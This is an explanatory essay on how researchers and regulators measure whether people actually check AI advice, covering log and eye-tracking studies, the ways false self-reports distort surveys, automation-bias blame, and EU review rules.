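In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer to each question was already on the screen, and it was wrong about half the time. The researchers did not ask participants what they had checked because they worried that asking after every task would tire them, and that some might not disclose what they had done.

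Eighty-two people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool on every question, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference, so most people seem to have followed a habit rather than reacted to something odd in the answer. The true share who never check may be higher, because the researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

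People who opened more ordinary web pages did not answer more accurately. They may have missed what the pages said, or they may have read carefully and become more convinced of the chatbot's wrong answer. The second is possible because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and when the chatbot was wrong, it gave the most common misleading answer in the search results. The extension didn't record what people did on each page, so we can't tell from the log which happened.

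A smaller study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), is more encouraging about checking. It describes 11 cases in which people submitted a correct answer after ChatGPT had given them a wrong one. In 7 of them, the person had checked sources. But the study doesn't report how often people checked sources and still got the answer wrong, so we can't tell how much the checking helped.

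Measured rates of checking also depend on which clicks a researcher records. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, so a log of clicks on references would have missed nearly all of their checking. Low rates of reference use in other studies may therefore understate how much people check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on the references in a chatbot's answer. Both figures were below 25% for every chatbot, and for ChatGPT they were about 22% and 12%.

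A record of the conversation has the same weakness. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question. The researchers took this as a sign of blind trust, but some people may have worked through the answer themselves before accepting it.

### Programmers who said they read more thoroughly

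In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files, then collected the participants' own accounts in interviews. People had written all the code, but labels in some files attributed certain passages to an AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. If participants read a passage differently when it was labelled, the label was probably the reason.

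Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did spend longer looking at it, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one complex passage of 25 lines. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without a label. The researchers treat short steps as a sign of line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming, so they concluded that people had spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

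This depends on what "thorough" means. A programmer who reads a passage twice at the usual pace, or stops to work out what a condition does, could fairly call the review more thorough, even though their eyes would move in steps of the usual length. The researchers had planted faults in the files, and counting how many of these participants found would have been a better test. They chose not to, and told participants they wouldn't assess performance.

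A group average also can't show whether individuals described themselves accurately. That requires comparing how people who reported a change looked at the code with how everyone else did. Twelve participants said they had judged the labelled code by different criteria, but the researchers found no consistent pattern of eye movements that distinguished them from the other twenty.

More specific reports matched the eye-movement record better. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Some participants said they had treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it, and their eyes did move back and forth between the two. The researchers analysed the interviews and eye movements together, which makes it easier to see a pattern in the eye movements that fits what participants said. Still, Ericsson and Simon's model would predict this result, because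 people attend to a comparison while they are making it, whereas "more thoroughly" sums up a whole session.

### Planting errors in the AI's advice

Experimenters can plant an error and see whether it gets through. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, yet they submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous ones without any edits. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. This is good evidence that physicians would let errors through, but it doesn't show why. They may not have read the drafts, or they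 may have read them and missed the mistakes.

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. They saw AI advice with errors planted for six of the X-rays. The study recorded their checking with software that logged whether they zoomed in or inspected part of the image, and an eye tracker that measured how long they looked at it. Half the participants could also open a card suggesting where on the image to look.

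When people without the card received wrong advice, they accepted it with no logged check 37.5% of the time. Many of these decisions probably still followed some kind of check, because people can examine an X-ray without zooming in. When the advice was wrong, this group looked at the X-ray for an average of 4.3 seconds and moved their eyes between the advice and the image about six times.

The decisions also suggest that the log is an imperfect measure of checking. We can calculate from Han and colleagues' percentages that people without the card rejected wrong advice about 60% of the time when the log showed a check and 47% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. If the log had cleanly separated people who checked from people who didn't, and checking worked, the difference should have been much larger. Han and colleagues warn that eye movements don't prove comprehension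 either.

Asking people for their opinion of the AI would not be enough to establish how they checked its recommendation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians' ratings of how useful they had found four kinds of AI explanation did not correlate with how often they had looked at the explanations.

### How false claims distort a survey

None of these studies compares each person's claim to have made a particular check with a log of that check, so none shows how often people falsely claim to have checked. We can use invented figures to see how much that rate would matter.

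Imagine a company where 60% of employees check an AI's answers before using them. In a survey, 95% of the people who check say so, and 40% of the people who don't check say that they do. If *p* is the share who really check, *s* the share of checkers who say so, and *f* the false-claim rate, then the share who report checking is

*R* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73.

The survey overstates checking by 13 percentage points. That might not matter if the researcher only wanted to know whether checking had improved, but false claims distort changes too:

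| What the company does | Really check | False-claim rate | Survey shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 73% |
| Runs a course that improves checking | 70% | 40% | 78.5% |
| Sends a reminder that changes only what people say | 60% | 60% | 81% |
| Runs a course that improves checking and makes people more candid | 70% | 20% | 72.5% |

The first course raises the share of people who check by 10 points but the share who say they do in the survey by only 5.5, because many of the people it persuaded to check were already claiming to. The smaller change takes more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the course's effect, a researcher comparing trained with untrained employees would need about 350 people in each group with a perfect record of who checked, but about 950 in each with the survey.

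The reminder is a bigger problem because it changes nobody's behaviour but still appears to produce an 8-point gain. A manager who relied on the survey would choose the reminder over the course that works. If a course also makes people more honest, the survey result can fall slightly while checking improves.

These effects are large enough to matter in published surveys. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counts people as verifiers if they report cross-checking AI output with any external source, and treats differences of five percentage points or more as practically meaningful. If 60% of the people in each of two groups really checked, and the share of non-checkers who falsely said they had was 12.5 points higher in one group, the reported checking rates would differ by five points.

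Larger differences are harder to attribute to misreporting alone. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) found that 32.6% of students reported no checking of AI output for team projects, 25.2 percentage points more than for individual assignments. Students in a team may find it easier to admit that they didn't check, since a teammate might have done so. But if 60% really checked in both settings, the false-claim rate would have had to fall from about 89% to 26% to produce the whole change. It is more likely that students did check less in teams, though we can't tell from the survey how much less.

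False claims also hide how much checking helps. Suppose employees who check catch 90% of the AI's errors, and those who don't check catch 10%. A researcher with only the survey has to compare people by what they say:

| | Really checked | Didn't check | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they checked (73% of employees) | 57% | 16% | 72.5% |
| Say they didn't (27% of employees) | 3% | 24% | 18.9% |

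The difference between the groups shrinks from 80 points to about 54. People who say they checked miss 27.5% of the errors, and nearly three-quarters of those misses come from people who never looked. A researcher relying on self-reports could also mistake these misses for a serious problem of people looking without noticing.

### Correcting the survey with a log

A researcher can estimate *s* and *f* by logging what some of the employees do as well as surveying them. They can then work backwards from the survey result:

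*p* = (*R* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction assumes that the logged employees misreport as often as everyone else, and that the rate of misreporting hasn't changed since the researcher measured it. A researcher who applied the old false-claim rate of 40% after the reminder would calculate that 74.5% of employees now check, which would increase the false gain from 8 points to 14.5. To evaluate a reminder or a course, the researcher therefore needs logs from before and after it, or from people who received it and people who didn't.

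Logging can also change what people say. Yazan and colleagues' participants had installed the extension themselves and could see which pages it recorded. Employees who could see what was logged would have little reason to claim checks they hadn't made. Suppose only 10% of the logged employees who didn't check falsely claimed they had. The researcher would apply that rate to the whole company and get (0.73 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or 74%, which is no better than the raw survey result of 73%.

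Even when the assumptions hold, the formula magnifies chance errors in the survey because the researcher divides by *s* − *f*. Dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles the errors. If 85% of the people who didn't check claimed they had, the researcher would divide by 0.10, and the errors would grow tenfold.

If the logged employees are a random sample of the company, it can be better to skip the formula and estimate the checking rate directly from the log. With 100 people logged, that estimate would be about 60%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. The corrected survey figure would have a margin of about 13 points however many people answered the survey, mainly because the false-claim rate would be estimated from only the 40 or so logged people who didn't check. The formula is more useful when a researcher can log people in one office but wants to know about others, where people may check more or less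 often but are likely to misreport at similar rates.

The difference in errors caught needs a separate correction. Of the people who say they checked, 78% really did, as did 11% of those who say they didn't. These figures differ by 67 points, so the researcher sees only 67% of the true 80-point difference in errors caught, or about 54 points. Dividing 54 by 0.67 recovers the true difference. But this works only if people who falsely claim to have checked catch as many errors as other people who don't check, and they may be more careless in general.

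At best, these corrections recover the share of people who did what the log records. If the log records only clicks on a chatbot's references, the corrected figure will leave out people who checked only in other ways. If it records that people opened a document, the figure will include those who absorbed nothing from it.

### Did the operator know?

A corrected percentage is of little use after an accident, when investigators want to know what one person did and how much to blame them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that the blame depends on what the person knew. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they follow it despite being aware of such evidence.

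Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence, because the person should have looked. In strong automation bias, people defer to the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own simply because it comes from the system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this deference interferes with people's autonomy and, where the stakes are high, with their duty to exercise human judgement.

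Neither charge applies if the reviewer had no practical access to the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role requires could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable time and effort. A reviewer whose employer allowed ten seconds per case may not have had access in this sense, even if every document was one click away.

A log can be strong evidence of the weak form. If an operator never opened the nitrogen flow meter, and nothing else would have revealed the fault, they did not consult the evidence. But a log can't establish the strong form, because it doesn't record what the operator was aware of.

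An operator who opened the meter but never registered the number doesn't fit either form well. The second Berlin experiment may have included up to four such people. It seems unfair to call them negligent in the same way as someone who never looked. If they hadn't noticed the contradiction, they didn't knowingly defer to the aid either. Some of the responsibility might lie with whoever gave them a side task to do every minute.

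Some people may doubt that the strong form exists, because those who give up their own view for the system's may never have been confident in their own, and it may then be rational to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few such applicants, but defers to it because it has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues think that, if the decision proves wrong, we can call it biased however unsure the officer was, because the officer had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case.

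The example is persuasive as long as the officer had that reason in mind. An officer who learned about the gap in the data a year ago and didn't think of it that day was forgetful rather than deferential. A log of the documents the officer opened would be the same in both cases. Investigators could ask, but an officer facing blame has an interest in the answer.

A better approach is to record people's own judgements before they see the system's advice. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without help from an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. In 38 of these, the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. In the other 29, the AI's advice improved the estimate.

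Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from another player's record whether that player would cooperate in a game. Of those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6% chose to cooperate. When advice presented as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation, 44% cooperated. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

These experiments show that people sometimes follow an AI against a view they had already formed, which no log of clicks could reveal. But they may no longer have held that view when they decided, since advice can change a person's mind. An organisation could collect the same kind of record by having reviewers enter their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would slow reviews, and reviewers who have already committed to an answer may treat the AI's advice differently.

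### What regulators accept as a real review

Regulators also have to decide whether a person really reviewed an automated decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, argue that a reviewer who passively approves the system's output does not provide the required oversight.

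The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They also say that organisations should record how far people are involved. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

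These rules mostly cover whether reviewers can check and whether records exist. They don't set a test for whether a reviewer took in the evidence in a particular case. An organisation might cite how often its reviewers overrule the AI, but a low rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve everything.

An organisation cannot assume that reviewers will check recommendations because it has made them responsible. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. People told that the system could make errors checked more intensively, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. More intensive checking was associated with better choices of applicants.

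An organisation could produce stronger evidence by occasionally giving its reviewers a recommendation it knows to be wrong and recording how many they catch. It would have to intercept each of these cases before the decision affected anyone. Reviewers who know about the practice may also check more than usual. That would be a problem for a researcher, but the organisation would probably welcome the extra checking.
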